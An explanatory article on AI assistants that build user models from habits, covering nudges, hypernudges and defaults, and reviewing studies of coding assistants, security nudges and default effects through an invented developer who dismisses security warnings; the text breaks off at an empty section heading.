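# AI assistants that learn their users' habits: nudges, defaults and their side effects on professionals

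## What an assistant that learns its user's habits does

An AI assistant that learns its user's habits records how that person works and uses the record to build a user model, which is everything the assistant has stored or inferred about the person's habits, skills, preferences and likely responses. It uses this model to decide what to show, preselect and suggest. Coding tools and general chatbots now come with user models, and many of their users are professionals at work.

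These assistants draw on choice architecture, an idea from behavioural economics that the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised in their 2008 book *Nudge*. The term means the arrangement of options, order, wording and presets within which someone decides. Every screen has one, since something has to come first in a list and a box starts either ticked or empty. Designers used to pick a single arrangement for everybody. *Persuasion Meets AI* (2020), a paper on software that helps people resist online deception, described privacy nudges as generally "one-size-fits-all". Software that models its user can pick a different arrangement for each person and change it over time.

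In an invented example, a software developer maintains a company's payment system. Like nearly all software, the system relies on components, which are packages of ready-made code that other people write and update. Old versions often contain known security holes, so her coding assistant warns her when a component is outdated. The warnings tend to arrive while she is busy with something else. Over several months she has closed almost every one within seconds, and the assistant has learned this habit. The code-hosting company GitHub sells a real coding assistant, Copilot, that stores what GitHub calls "implied or stated" preferences of the developers who use it.

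### The cycle

The assistant first observes what its user does. In the developer's case, it records that a warning appeared, that she closed it after two seconds, and that the component stayed at its old version. An assistant can also ask people about themselves, but *Persuasion Meets AI* points out that there is less need to ask when software can build a model of the user from large data sets.

Next, the assistant infers a general statement from the forty closed warnings, such as "dismisses warnings about outdated components", and stores it. This statement goes beyond the evidence, because the clicks would look the same if she reviewed all her components on Fridays with another tool, knew that the component in question never handles outside data, or was simply late with a release. Gaertner (2026), in *A Durable Synthesis of You*, similarly argues that the memory logs people can now carry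 from one chatbot to another consist mostly of a system's interpretations of things they mentioned in passing.

The assistant then changes the order, detail, wording or timing of information to fit the user model, which is called adaptive presentation. The same inference about the developer can support opposite changes. The assistant could shrink the warnings to a small icon, which would make her habit more comfortable. It could also hold the warnings until she finishes a task, explain what an attacker could do with the old version, or preselect the upgrade, all of which might weaken her habit. The choice depends on the goal the designers set.

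The altered screen influences what she does, and the assistant then observes her again, so its record now includes behaviour it helped to produce. This feedback loop can mislead the people who run the assistant. If the icon hides the warnings, she has none left to dismiss, and a designer who counts dismissals will see a great improvement even though the components are still ageing.

In *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior* (2026), a field study of household-style resource use, a language model wrote each participant a weekly message about saving electricity and hot water. Before each message, the system received the participant's latest consumption, its earlier suggestions and any comments the participant had made on them. It then updated a running summary of the participant, compared their consumption with that of similar people, and used the result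 to write a suggestion. The model was given the same instructions each week, with only the information about the participant updated.

An assistant has no record of a new user's habits to learn from. *NudgeRank* (2024) describes a system that sends health nudges at scale, in which a new user can receive messages that other people in the same demographic group opened. The system also varies the messages it sends, partly to collect more data about what people respond to.

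How long an inference lasts is also a design decision. GitHub deletes any stored preference that goes unused for 28 days, but the 28 days may restart each time Copilot checks an entry and uses it. A wrong inference that shapes a developer's work every day could therefore last indefinitely, unless she or an administrator deletes it or Copilot judges that it no longer applies.

### Nudges and their neighbours

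An assistant can influence a choice in several ways, and everyday speech runs them together.

| Term | Meaning | A case at work |
|---|---|---|
| Nudge | A change in how a choice is presented that makes one option likelier while leaving the others open and cheap to take | A hospital's prescribing screen lists the generic drug above the branded one; either takes one click |
| Default | The option that takes effect if the user does nothing | A clinic's records system books a follow-up visit in six weeks unless the doctor enters another date |
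| Recommendation | An open statement that one option suits the person or the task | Accounting software marks one tax category as the best fit for an invoice |
| Mandate | A rule that rules out the other options or penalises them | A bank's payment system blocks a large transfer until a second employee approves it |
| Persuasion | An attempt to change what someone believes or wants, by reasons or by appeals to feeling | A safety officer tells a site manager how a missing guard rail led to a fall, and argues for replacing it |

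Unlike the other interventions, a mandate leaves the user no freedom to refuse. Thaler and Sunstein define a nudge as something that forbids no options, leaves economic incentives largely unchanged, and is easy and cheap to avoid. Mills (2022), in *Finding the ‘nudge’ in hypernudge*, doubts that even a speed hump meets this definition, because a driver who ignores it risks discomfort or a damaged car. By the same reasoning, a warning that a developer can dismiss only by filling in a long justification form is closer to a mandate, even if the vendor calls it a nudge.

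A nudge differs from a recommendation in that it doesn't name a preferred option. *AI as Extraherics* (2024), a paper on AI tools meant to exercise people's thinking, describes a software development tool that keeps a changing list of packages that may be relevant but recommends none of them. The list still steers the developer, who is more likely to use a package she can see. Putting a star beside one entry would be a recommendation, and also moving that entry to the top would combine a recommendation with a nudge. Such combinations are common. *Digital Nudging with Recommender Systems* (2020) collected 87 nudging mechanisms and noted that researchers had not yet explored in depth how recommendation and nudging relate.

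Persuasion works by changing beliefs, so the safety officer fails if the site manager remains unconvinced. A nudge can lead the doctor to prescribe the generic drug without forming any opinion about drug lists. A default requires even less, since it affects people who never look at it. People tend to keep whatever the default is, and it counts as a nudge as long as it is easy to change.

### Hypernudges

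In *'Hypernudge'* (2016), the legal scholar Karen Yeung coined the term for a nudge that software continually updates using data about the person. Yeung compared a speed hump with Google Maps directions, neither of which compels the driver. A speed hump slows all traffic, even ambulances, while Google Maps responds to each driver. When a driver ignores a turn, it adjusts its next suggestion using the car's new position and live congestion data.

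Yeung describes three ways that data keeps such a nudge up to date. First, what a person sees changes in response to their own behaviour and surroundings. For example, the coding assistant detects that the developer reads warnings on quiet afternoons and starts sending them then. Second, data goes back to whoever designed the choice, who can store it and use it for other purposes, such as when the assistant's vendor uses her dismissals in a different product. Third, trends across the whole population change what each individual sees, so the developer is shown a wording that worked on thousands of others.

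Yeung called the result "nimble, unobtrusive and highly potent". The first two qualities follow from the design. Potency has to be measured, but Yeung argued for it from the mechanism and from scale, since one algorithmic nudge can reach millions of people at once, while a speed hump affects a car or two at a time. Yeung worried more about whether this kind of influence is legitimate, a dispute that began with ordinary nudges.

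Mills accepts the concept of a hypernudge but defines it more narrowly, as a system of nudges that change over time and in response to feedback. Mills treats it as an arrangement of nudges, not another type of nudge, and does not think personalisation alone is enough. In one American programme, for example, school districts texted students about applying for financial aid for college, and each message depended on whether the student needed to begin, finish or check the extra documents. The programme needed only a short script and an ordinary texting system. It sent the texts at set intervals and changed them only when the student made progress. Google Maps, by contrast, changes in real time and takes account of much besides the driver.

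The weekly messages about electricity and hot water fall somewhere between these cases. They respond to feedback and draw on much data about the person, but they arrive only as often as the texts. Many workplace assistants will be just as hard to classify. Mills's definition does make clear that an auditor has to examine the sequence of warnings to the developer, how she reacted to them, and what the assistant changed as a result. The influence lies in that sequence, and a screenshot of one warning could show an ordinary nudge.

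### The user adapts too

Developers also adjust to the assistant, partly by design. According to GitHub, developers without stored memory have to repeat their conventions in each request or maintain files of standing instructions, and Copilot's memory reduces the need for both. But a developer who stops writing instructions also stops stating what she wants in her own words, so the assistant increasingly relies on inferring it.

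She also learns how the assistant responds to her actions. If closing a warning twice makes that kind of warning go away, she may start closing warnings to stop them permanently, when before she only meant to postpone them. She may switch the assistant off altogether, as the investor and blogger Siegler (2026), in *Profoundly Proactive*, expects people to do when their assistants contact them too often. After a few weeks without warnings, she may also assume that her components are up to date, when in fact the assistant has learned not to bother her. This last adjustment is the riskiest and is harder to see than the others.

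In October 2026 OpenAI extended this mutual adjustment in Codex, its coding assistant. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, a suggestion for the user's next message may appear in the message box after Codex replies. The user presses Tab to accept it and can edit it before sending. The feature is on by default for subscribers who have it, but the suggestion itself is not a default, because nothing happens unless the user presses a key. Codex bases these predictions on the current conversation, not on a long-term profile. If an assistant did build a long-term profile from such messages, it would be learning partly from its own wording.

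### Products in late 2026

An early ancestor of these products, the animated Office Assistant that Microsoft shipped with Office 97, guessed from people's actions what they were trying to do and popped up to offer help. Today's assistants store far more about each person. In March 2026, Google released a tool for moving a person's stored memories from other assistants into its own, Gemini. In June, Gangwar (2026) reported in *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you* that ChatGPT can now revise its memories over time to keep them relevant.

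Many of the newer assistants also act before anyone asks. Siegler describes services that watch a person's inbox, calendar and to-do list, decide what to nudge the person about, and sometimes propose acting on the person's behalf. Meta's Muse was still at the top of Apple's App Store six weeks after its launch. OpenAI introduced its version, called dots, on 29 September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, a dot starts with context from ChatGPT's memory and learns how its user likes to work, and the user chooses what it may do on its own. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* reports that subscribers to the cheaper Plus plan had dots worldwide by 2 December.

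Anthropic followed on 21 October with a preview of Claude Duet, which it built for professionals and small business owners. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026) describes a short brief each morning on the most important items in the user's connected apps, and messages during the day only when something needs attention. Deciding what counts as important is choice architecture, since the user may never make a decision about an item left out of the brief. Yeung distinguished systems that guide a person's decision from systems that make the decision automatically. Duet belongs to the first group because it checks with its user before acting on the user's behalf. An assistant with permission to act alone belongs to the second group for the tasks that permission covers, and "nudge" is the wrong word for what it does there.

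Coding assistants changed over the same year. In January Microsoft (2026) described a Copilot feature in Visual Studio, its programming environment, that detects preferences as a developer types requests and asks for confirmation before saving them. GitHub's Copilot Memory lets users inspect and delete what it has stored. GitHub turned it on by default for individual subscribers in March, and in May it began storing facts about the person as well as the code. *Copilot Memory supports user preferences for Pro, Pro+ users* (2026) gives mild examples: how someone likes to word a note on a code change, how to structure a proposed change, and what tone to take. Remembering a habit of dismissing security warnings would be more consequential.

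### Why professionals are a special case

Professionals know things that the assistant does not, so their reasons for ignoring it matter more than a shopper's. A developer who ignores a warning about an old component, for example, may have judged correctly that the component is harmless where it is used. The assistant could override good judgement by pressing her until she complies, or reinforce a bad habit by deferring to her. Her employer also relies on her expertise to catch the assistant's mistakes.

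Her choices also affect other people. If the payment system leaks card numbers, the customers suffer, though they never saw the warning or had any say in how often it appeared. A doctor's patients and a lawyer's clients are in the same position. The user's preferences alone are therefore a poor guide to what the assistant should do. GitHub Copilot happens to reflect this when it reviews code, because it applies stored facts about the code but not the developer's personal preferences.

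Finally, someone other than the user often chooses the tool and its settings. OpenAI's dots were switched off when it first offered them to large organisations. On 18 November 2026 they became available by default in eligible corporate, educational and healthcare workspaces unless an administrator opted out. Employers must enable Copilot's memory before staff can use it, and each developer may then opt out. Employers who had already enabled the earlier kind of memory got the personal kind automatically (GitHub, *Copilot Memory supports user preferences for Business, Enterprise*, 2026). The organisation that pays for the licence owns the stored preferences, and its administrators can view, export or delete them. If a developer changes employers and uses the new employer's licence, Copilot will not retrieve what it learned about her at her old job.

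## Deciding what the assistant should learn about its user

Whoever designs or buys an assistant must first decide what goes into its user model. More data helps only a little with this decision, because several descriptions of the same developer would fit the record whether it held forty closed warnings or four hundred. The designer also has to choose how the data reaches the language model that writes the assistant's replies, since this determines whether she can find and correct a wrong description.

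### Where a user model comes from

The most straightforward source of information about users is what they state themselves, such as when they pick a programming language, enter a job title, or write standing instructions about which libraries to avoid.

Conversation memory is what the assistant keeps from earlier exchanges. Users can ask it to remember something, but few of its memories start that way. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the ChatGPT histories of 80 people who had requested their data under European law and donated it. Only 4% of the 2,050 memories in these histories followed a request to remember something, although the researchers searched for words such as "remember" and "store" and may have missed requests worded differently. They judged 84% of the memories to be directly grounded in what the user had said.

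Logged actions, such as clicks, edits and closed warnings, are far more plentiful but vaguer. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) is a test for personal assistants built from more than a million anonymised social media actions. Only about 5% of the signals were explicit, such as a like or a comment. In nearly 64% of the recorded events, the person skipped something.

Inferred traits are conclusions, such as "novice" or "impatient", that software draws from the other sources. Sampson and Bogen (2025), in *It’s (Getting) Personal*, explain that another AI model often draws these conclusions and compresses a person's behaviour into a long string of numbers. It is then hard for anyone to tell which characteristics the numbers capture, let alone correct them.

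### How it reaches the language model

The simplest way to give an assistant information about its user is to add text to each request. The software includes the user's settings and instructions, along with earlier messages from the same conversation or a summary of them. The language model uses this text as context, and its weights, the numbers fixed in training, do not change.

A retrieved memory is also text, but the software stores it elsewhere and looks it up when it seems relevant, often by comparing meanings as well as keywords. A wrong memory therefore does harm only when the software retrieves it, which makes the error hard to trace. GitHub stores each personal preference that Copilot saves with a citation to the evidence, sometimes in the user's own words, so a developer can at least see where it came from. GitHub (2026) announced in May that Copilot's request to save a memory now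 also shows whether it will be a personal preference or a fact visible to everyone working on the code. This helps developers avoid saving a personal shortcut as advice to the whole team.

The third route is training. Designers turn users' behaviour into a reward, then adjust the model's weights, or the ranking of its suggestions, to increase that reward. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe how the coding company Cursor trains Tab, a feature that predicts a developer's next edit. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor retrains it on the record of accepted and rejected suggestions, releasing new versions throughout the day. A developer cannot find and delete an entry for what Tab has learned from her. The suggestions she sees also depend on other developers' habits, because they all train the same model.

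Designers can also train a small set of extra weights for each user. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, recommends using text for immediate context and training for stable, long-term preferences. In professional tools, this is a reason to delay training and first record new inferences in a readable note, which is safer because nobody knows at first which preferences are stable.

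### One habit, four reasons

The developer's closed warnings have at least four possible explanations, and each calls for a different response.

| Why she closes the warning | What would help | What would backfire |
|---|---|---|
| It is a false alarm | Drop this warning, and bring it back if the component's role changes | Repeating it, so that she trusts the next warning less |
| She is rushed | Keep it open and show it when she finishes her task | Dropping it, which leaves a real hole in the payment system |
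| She does not understand it | Explain what an attacker could do, and offer the upgrade | Waiting for a quiet moment, when it will be just as obscure |
| She has accepted the risk | Record her reason and a date to review it, then stay quiet | Explaining a danger she has already assessed |

An assistant that knows only that a user clicks past a warning should probably assume that she is rushed, not that the warning is a false alarm. If it wrongly assumes she is rushed, she sees a few unnecessary warnings, but if it wrongly assumes a false alarm, it stops showing the warning and nobody sees it again.

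Designers often hope that repeated behavior will reveal what a user prefers. Jiang and colleagues never infer a preference from a single skip, because the person might have been busy or distracted. They give each explicit action that supports a preference one point and each implicit action half a point. They require 20 points to infer a lasting preference from explicit evidence and 50 from implicit evidence, but only 3 for a short-term interest. They chose these values to suit their own data, but the caution is sensible. The developer's forty closed warnings, counted as implicit evidence, would earn 20 of the 50 points needed for a lasting preference.

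Repeated behavior is unlikely to be accidental, but it can still have several explanations. A developer who closes warnings every day may be rushed, may find them confusing, or may be right that they are false alarms. To find out which, a designer needs evidence that would differ between these explanations. If the developer is rushed, she should close fewer warnings in quiet weeks. If the warnings confuse her, she may open the details and then leave without acting. If some kinds of warning are false alarms, she should close those and deal promptly with the others.

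The assistant can also ask users for their reasons. Dependabot, GitHub's system for warning about vulnerable components, requires a reason when another program dismisses an alert on a developer's behalf. Debian's *dependabot_alerts.go*, a code file for connecting to GitHub, lists the five permitted reasons: a fix has started, the alert is inaccurate, nobody has the capacity to deal with it, the vulnerable code is not used, or the risk is tolerable. These cover three of the four rows in the table. The list has no option for "I don't understand this", the only reason an explanation could address.

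Developers can also add a comment. In a sample record from GitHub, a developer marked an alert as a tolerable risk and wrote that it "is accurate but we use a sanitizer", meaning code that cleans incoming data. An assistant can learn more from that comment than from forty clicks. GitHub also lets teams write rules that dismiss certain alerts automatically. Dismissed alerts remain available for review, and GitHub can reopen them if the facts change, for example if a component used only in development moves into the live product. An assistant that learns to hide warnings likewise needs to keep them available and be able to restore them when circumstances change.

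### When more use means less benefit

People sometimes click without a considered reason. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that behavioural signals collected in bulk disproportionately reflect fast, emotional reactions. Logs record only revealed preferences, which *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used* (2024) describes as the choices people make among the options they notice. The paper distinguishes these from considered preferences, the choices people would make with adequate information, better options and enough self-control.

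*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models mathematically what can happen when a system infers what users want from what they do. Its example is a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps. A host who takes this as a sign of enjoyment will refill the bowl, but the guest may want it taken away.

Their model describes someone scrolling through a feed, one item after another, and divides the person into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the current item. System 2 plans ahead, and its interests count as the person's real ones. Four quantities matter:

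- *v* is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
- *W* is the value of whatever else the person could be doing.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- *p* is the chance that an item hooks system 1, which then takes the next item without thinking. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

A session has two phases. In the first, system 2 is interested and gains *v* − *W* from each item, for an average of 1/(1 − *q*) items. In the second, system 2 has had enough, but system 1 carries on for an average of *p*/(1 − *p*) more items, each of which wastes time worth *W*. Adding the phases gives

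expected length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Raising *p* makes the session longer and the benefit smaller. Suppose *v* is 2, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.8. With no moreishness (*p* = 0), the user views five items on average and gains 5. When *p* is 0.5, they view six and gain 4, and when *p* is 0.75, they view eight and gain 2. At about 0.83, they view ten and gain nothing. Beyond that, system 2 expects a loss and the user stops visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in general, if only *p* can change, the value that gives the longest sessions gives the user no benefit.

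Sessions can also get longer because the designers improve the content, raising *v* and *q*, and in that case users benefit more. The designers cannot tell from session length alone whether this has happened. The model assumes a company that wants only to benefit its users, but the company still goes wrong because it infers what they want from what they do.

This is a theory of social media, and it makes simplifying assumptions, such as that people can accurately predict how much they will gain from a visit. It also applies to an assistant whose designers count messages, accepted suggestions or minutes of use. In the model, people who expect a loss stay away, which at least alerts the company. The problem is worse at work, because a developer whose employer requires the tool can't stay away. In the same example with *p* at 0.9, she would go through fourteen items and lose 4, and the usage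 figures would be the highest so far.

She could try to retrain the assistant by changing what she clicks on, but *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) shows how much effort this can take. In one example, a person wants calm music while working, but the service profits from longer listening. If livelier music keeps this listener on three times as long, they must decline it more than two-thirds of the time before the service gains more by offering calm music. Retraining is harder still when other users' tastes have shaped the service's defaults. It would take less effort for the designers to collect a little evidence beyond behaviour, such as by occasionally asking whether last week's suggestions were worth the interruption.

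### Learning from experts who may be wrong

Copying experts may keep an assistant from learning bad habits, since experts' habits should be good. In *ContextBuddy*, Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) tried this for security analysts, who decide which alerts about suspicious network traffic are attacks. Their assistant learns which information analysts look up before deciding, such as the number of data packets or their contents, and suggests what to look at for each new alert.

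One of the methods they tested was inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, programmers specify a reward and the software learns by trial and error which actions earn the most. The inverse method starts with a record of an expert's actions and searches for a reward that would make those actions the best choice. If analysts always check packet contents before ruling on a certain kind of alert, the software infers that the contents are valuable for such alerts. It then learns to pursue the inferred reward, which lets it handle alerts the analysts never saw.

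Singh and colleagues used an adversarial version, in which a second program is trained to distinguish the expert's records from the imitator's, and the imitator improves by fooling it. Their best results, which are also their main ones, came from generative adversarial imitation learning, a closely related method that trains the imitator the same way but doesn't try to recover a reward that could be reused elsewhere.

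Because records of real analysts' work are scarce, the researchers trained programs to simulate the experts, using two public collections of network traffic. The training rewarded correct and confident verdicts and slightly penalized unnecessary lookups. With ContextBuddy's help, the simulated analysts' scores, which combine missed attacks and false alarms, improved by 2.5% on one collection and 9% on the other.

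The researchers then tested 13 people, 12 of whom had never used an intrusion detection system. Each person classified four alerts under each condition. When they saw only the information ContextBuddy had selected, instead of all of it, their accuracy rose from 65.4% to 86.5% and their time per alert fell from 187 seconds to 142. When they could switch between the two views, accuracy fell back to 65.4%, but this condition always came last, so they may have been tired. The study shows that a good selection can help beginners, but not whether it would help experienced analysts, who already know where to look.

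ContextBuddy's design assumes that analysts behave rationally. Suppose that a team skips packet contents on night shifts because everyone is exhausted. The software would infer a reward that makes skipping sensible, as if packet contents were not worth the time, and would then recommend the shortcut to the day shift as expert practice. Learning from many analysts would not fix this, because it reduces the influence of one person's quirks but reinforces mistakes that the analysts share.

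ContextBuddy improved on the simulated analysts, even for types of attack that they handled badly. But both the analysts and the separate program that gave the verdicts had learned from traffic with known, correct labels. If a security team trained that program on its own past verdicts instead, a mistake its analysts shared would appear in both their decisions and the program's verdicts. A team that wants an assistant to copy its analysts should therefore train it mainly on cases in which a later investigation confirmed the verdict.

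In about 15 cases, a simulated analyst changed a right answer to a wrong one after taking ContextBuddy's suggestion. Most of these changes labeled harmless traffic as an attack, but four labeled a real attack as harmless. The simulated analysts accepted a suggestion whenever it raised their confidence, and people may do the same.

### Letting users configure it instead

A designer can avoid much of this guesswork by letting users choose their own settings. In *Configurable AI Coding Assistants*, Koshchenko, Zakharov and colleagues (2026) asked 56 professional developers to rate 33 possible settings, then had seven of them lay out their ideal control panel. The developers rated settings at least moderately useful 72.6% of the time, but believed their current tools offered the settings only 35.6% of the time.

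The developers mostly wanted to control the assistant's replies and suggestions. About 91% saw a use for setting the length of replies, and 87.5% for hiding suggestions below a chosen level of confidence. Far fewer saw a use for telling the assistant their job title (35.7%) or their gender or pronouns (21.4%). In the design sessions, the developers left out 41% of the settings about the user and their personal context, compared with 12% of those about code suggestions.

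The sessions also give a reason to be careful about what an assistant learns. Developers wanted to set rules about code once per project but change other preferences from task to task. Several survey respondents wanted long answers for brainstorming and short ones for quick edits, so an assistant that learned a single preferred length from both would suit neither.

One weakness of settings is that people have to find them. Only 17.9% of the developers actively customised their tools, and 8.9% did not know that they could. The figures are probably worse in an ordinary office, because these were experienced users, the 56 who completed a survey sent to 3,000 people. Those with more than two years of AI use rated personal settings useful 68.4% of the time, against 47.1% for the rest. Koshchenko and colleagues asked what developers want and did not test whether a configured assistant works better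 than one that learns.

Users or their teams can reasonably set whatever has a right answer, such as security rules, and let the assistant learn small matters of style. For anything in between, the assistant can propose what it has noticed and wait for approval, as Microsoft's Visual Studio already does. Gârbacea argues that preferences users state should override those the software infers.

### What to leave out

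Some information should stay out of the user model however well it predicts behaviour. A useful test is whether it helps with the task the user asked for or only helps to pressure them. Knowing that the developer is new to encryption lets the assistant explain a warning better, but knowing that she gives in to the third reminder on a Friday afternoon only helps it pressure her. Dash and colleagues found psychological information in 52% of ChatGPT's memories, including an entry about someone's fear of failure in career decisions. A career coach might use that entry well, but in a workplace assistant it would mainly serve to pressure the user.

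Assistants need stricter limits on health and other sensitive information. OpenAI's policy is that ChatGPT should not store this information unless the user asks, yet 35% of the people in the same study had health information in its memory. The exact figure is uncertain because an AI model did the labelling and agreed with human checkers only 74% of the time on average. Sampson and Bogen recommend controls that tie information to a purpose, so that a condition someone mentions while asking about symptoms does not affect unrelated answers. They doubt that users can manage such controls across dozens of services, so the responsibility falls to whoever designs or buys the tool.

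The assistant should also keep some things the same for every user. Gârbacea would let it adapt tone, format and level of detail, but not factual accuracy or safety-critical information. The developer's habits might then change how a warning is worded, but not how severe the assistant says the flaw is.

Another danger at work is that the user model becomes a personnel file. GitHub lets administrators export developers' Copilot preferences, which may quote the developers directly. Singh and colleagues suggest training future versions of ContextBuddy on logs of which information analysts viewed and when. The same logs would let a manager rank analysts by speed. Data protection law restricts some of these uses, but a designer can prevent more of them by not keeping the data. ContextBuddy, for example, learns one set of patterns from all its analysts and keeps no individual profiles. Where the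 data is stored also matters. By default, VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, keeps its local memory files on the developer's own machine.

An employer has good reason to record who accepted a particular security risk and why. That record should stay with the decision, where colleagues can check it, and should not be used to judge the person in general. Otherwise the recorded reasons become unreliable. Some organisations require a reviewer to approve each dismissed alert, and in a sample from GitHub the reviewer turns down a request that reads "No bandwidth to fix this right now". A developer who expects a refusal, or expects it to count against her, may give "inaccurate" as her reason next time, and the assistant will learn that a real security hole is a false alarm.

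## Setting defaults, and when to personalise a secure one

When the developer adds a new service to the payment system, such as a program that emails receipts, her assistant fills in dozens of settings before she sees them. They control whether the service encrypts its traffic, whose requests it accepts and how long it keeps customer records. She will check a few and leave the rest, so whoever chose the defaults has made most of these decisions for her.

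A secure default is preset to the option that best protects systems or data, such as having encryption switched on. A personalised default is one the assistant chooses for each user based on a prediction about them. The two conflict when the assistant predicts that a user wants a protection switched off.

### Why defaults hold

People keep defaults partly because doing so takes no work, while changing one takes a click and sometimes an hour of reading. They also take a default as advice, because they assume that whoever set it thought it was the best option. Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size, adds to the effect because people treat the default as something they already have. If encryption is on by default, turning it off feels like giving up protection. Turning it on feels like giving up speed when the default is off.

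Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) call these mechanisms ease, endorsement and endowment in *When and why defaults influence decisions*. They pooled 58 sets of results, covering 73,675 people, that compared opt-out choices, where an option is preselected, with opt-in ones. Preselecting an option raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). For yes-or-no choices, that came to about 27 percentage points. The effect is large for a nudge. A similar analysis of nudges towards healthy eating found an effect of 0.23 standard deviations.

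The results also varied widely. Of the 58 studies, 46 showed a clear increase, ten showed no significant effect and two showed a decrease. Only about 2% of the variation was due to chance, and the rest came from real differences between the studies. A designer who expects 27 points from a new default may therefore get much more, or nothing. The researchers' check for missing studies suggested that the average was, if anything, too low, but publication bias is a wider problem in research on nudges.

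To explain the variation, two trained raters judged how strongly each study's design drew on each mechanism. Defaults worked better when they looked like advice or like the existing state of affairs. Ease made no measurable difference, but Jachimowicz and colleagues caution against concluding much from this, because few of the studies varied how hard it was to switch. In real systems, that difficulty varies a lot. Chile, for example, once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box, and later required a notarised statement.

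Defaults can imply advice, which is a particular problem for assistants that learn. A developer who finds encryption switched off may assume that her company's security team approved the setting, when the assistant only copied it from her last project. A short label giving the source of each default would correct this.

The effect of a default also depends on how much time people have to decide. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) reports four experiments, one of them on a nationally representative sample, in which preselecting the desired option helped more when people had little time, and made little or no difference when they had longer. A developer rushing to release a service is thus likely to keep more of the presets, including any wrong ones, than she would if she had more time.

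### Steering developers towards secure code

Some programming tools have insecure defaults. PyCrypto, a widely used package of encryption functions for Python, applied a weak mode of encryption unless the developer chose another, and its documentation did not warn against this. In *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too*, Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues (2018) kept the default but changed the package to show a warning in a program's output when it used one of the insecure functions they covered. The warning identified the problem and the line of code, explained the risk, provided secure code to copy, and described how to switch the warning off.

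The researchers randomly gave 53 developers, nearly all of them professionals, either the original package or the modified one. Each developer had to encrypt some text and store an encryption key safely. With the modified package, eight of the 11 solutions that triggered a warning ended up secure. With the original package, 22 solutions would have triggered a warning, and only one of those ended up secure.

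Of the solutions written with the modified package, 50.7% were secure, compared with 26.9% of those written with the original. The warnings had a limited effect because they covered only some mistakes, and half of the insecure cases in the modified group triggered none. Gorski and colleagues sent more than 38,000 invitations to find participants, so those who took part were unusually willing. The experiment measured their first encounter with the warnings, when people are most likely to read them.

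Fischer, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Stack Overflow Considered Helpful! Deep Learning Security Nudges Towards Stronger Cryptography*, intervened earlier, when developers look for code to copy on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site where much of the code is insecure. The researchers trained a neural network to recognise insecure encryption code and find secure examples that did the same job. Secure alternatives existed for 99.37% of the insecure examples, so developers rarely had to give up anything to be safe.

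The modified site put a warning on insecure code, with a list of safer alternatives below it. If someone copied the insecure code anyway, the rest of the page blurred and a reminder appeared. The site also moved posts containing only secure code to the top of the search results. Fischer and colleagues call this ordering a default, though they use the word loosely, because nothing takes effect until the developer picks a post.

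The researchers tested the site on 27 people, most of them students, who had an hour to complete five programming tasks. Sixteen used the version with warnings, recommendations and reminders, and 11 used the ordinary site. The researchers do not list the reordered search among the nudges in this test, so the test is better evidence for well-timed advice than for defaults.

The nudged group wrote significantly more secure code overall, but the benefit depended on the task. When participants had to create an encryption key, 84.6% of the nudged solutions were secure, compared with 40% of those written without nudges. When they had to make a program accept only one particular server, the figures were 76.9% and about 33%. Nearly everyone chose a secure encryption method with or without nudges. On the remaining two tasks, fewer than half of the nudged solutions were secure, and the improvement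 over the other group could have been due to chance.

On one of those two tasks, four people reused insecure code that the system had wrongly marked as recommended. On the other, everyone who failed had copied code clearly marked as insecure. Warnings alone did not stop people from copying insecure code, since both groups copied insecure and secure examples in the same proportion. The nudged group was more likely to discard the insecure code afterwards, probably because of the reminder. The list of alternatives had little effect, and participants followed its links only 22 times.

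### Relying on developers to ask for security

An employer might decide that none of this is necessary, because a developer can ask a capable assistant for secure code. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) had 44 professional developers complete two Java tasks, one with GitHub Copilot and one without. One task was to write code that connected securely to a server, and the other was to write code that let a desktop program read a person's Gmail account with that person's permission. The researchers told the developers in advance that security would count.

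None of the developers produced a fully secure solution, with or without Copilot, and Copilot made no significant difference to security. It did help them write working code. On the Gmail task, 20 of the 22 developers who used it succeeded, compared with 10 of the 22 who did not.

Only seven of the developers mentioned security to Copilot, and five of those had pasted the wording from the task description. Of the two who raised it deliberately, one asked for a security review, received sensible recommendations and finished without acting on them. The other told Copilot to act as a security expert and got code with all three of the flaws the researchers found in that task. Copilot then fixed one of them when asked to double-check.

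The developers also rarely knew that anything was wrong. After each task they rated whether they had solved it securely, and they said they had not in only 11 of 88 ratings.

Asking Copilot for more secure code works to some extent. In 38 of the saved conversations, Mousavi and colleagues later asked it to improve the code according to security best practices. Copilot then corrected 13 of 14 cases of an outdated or unspecified connection standard, and 42% of the cases in which the code failed to check the server's name. It still overlooked several flaws in the Gmail task.

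Copilot ran on GPT-4o in this study. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o, so a current assistant might write safer code without a reminder. The developers' failure to ask for secure code, or to notice when code was insecure, has less to do with the model, since they did no better on security without Copilot.

The study also provides some of the most direct evidence for secure defaults. Java automatically checks that a trusted authority has vouched for a server's certificate, its digital identity document. Only three of the 44 developers replaced this check with one that accepted any certificate. Checking that the certificate belongs to the right server required extra code in this task, and all 44 left it out. The two checks differ in other ways, so this was not a controlled comparison. The researchers had also installed the test server's certificate on every machine, so the secure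 default worked immediately. More people would probably turn it off in an office where it blocked their work.

### What a wrong default costs

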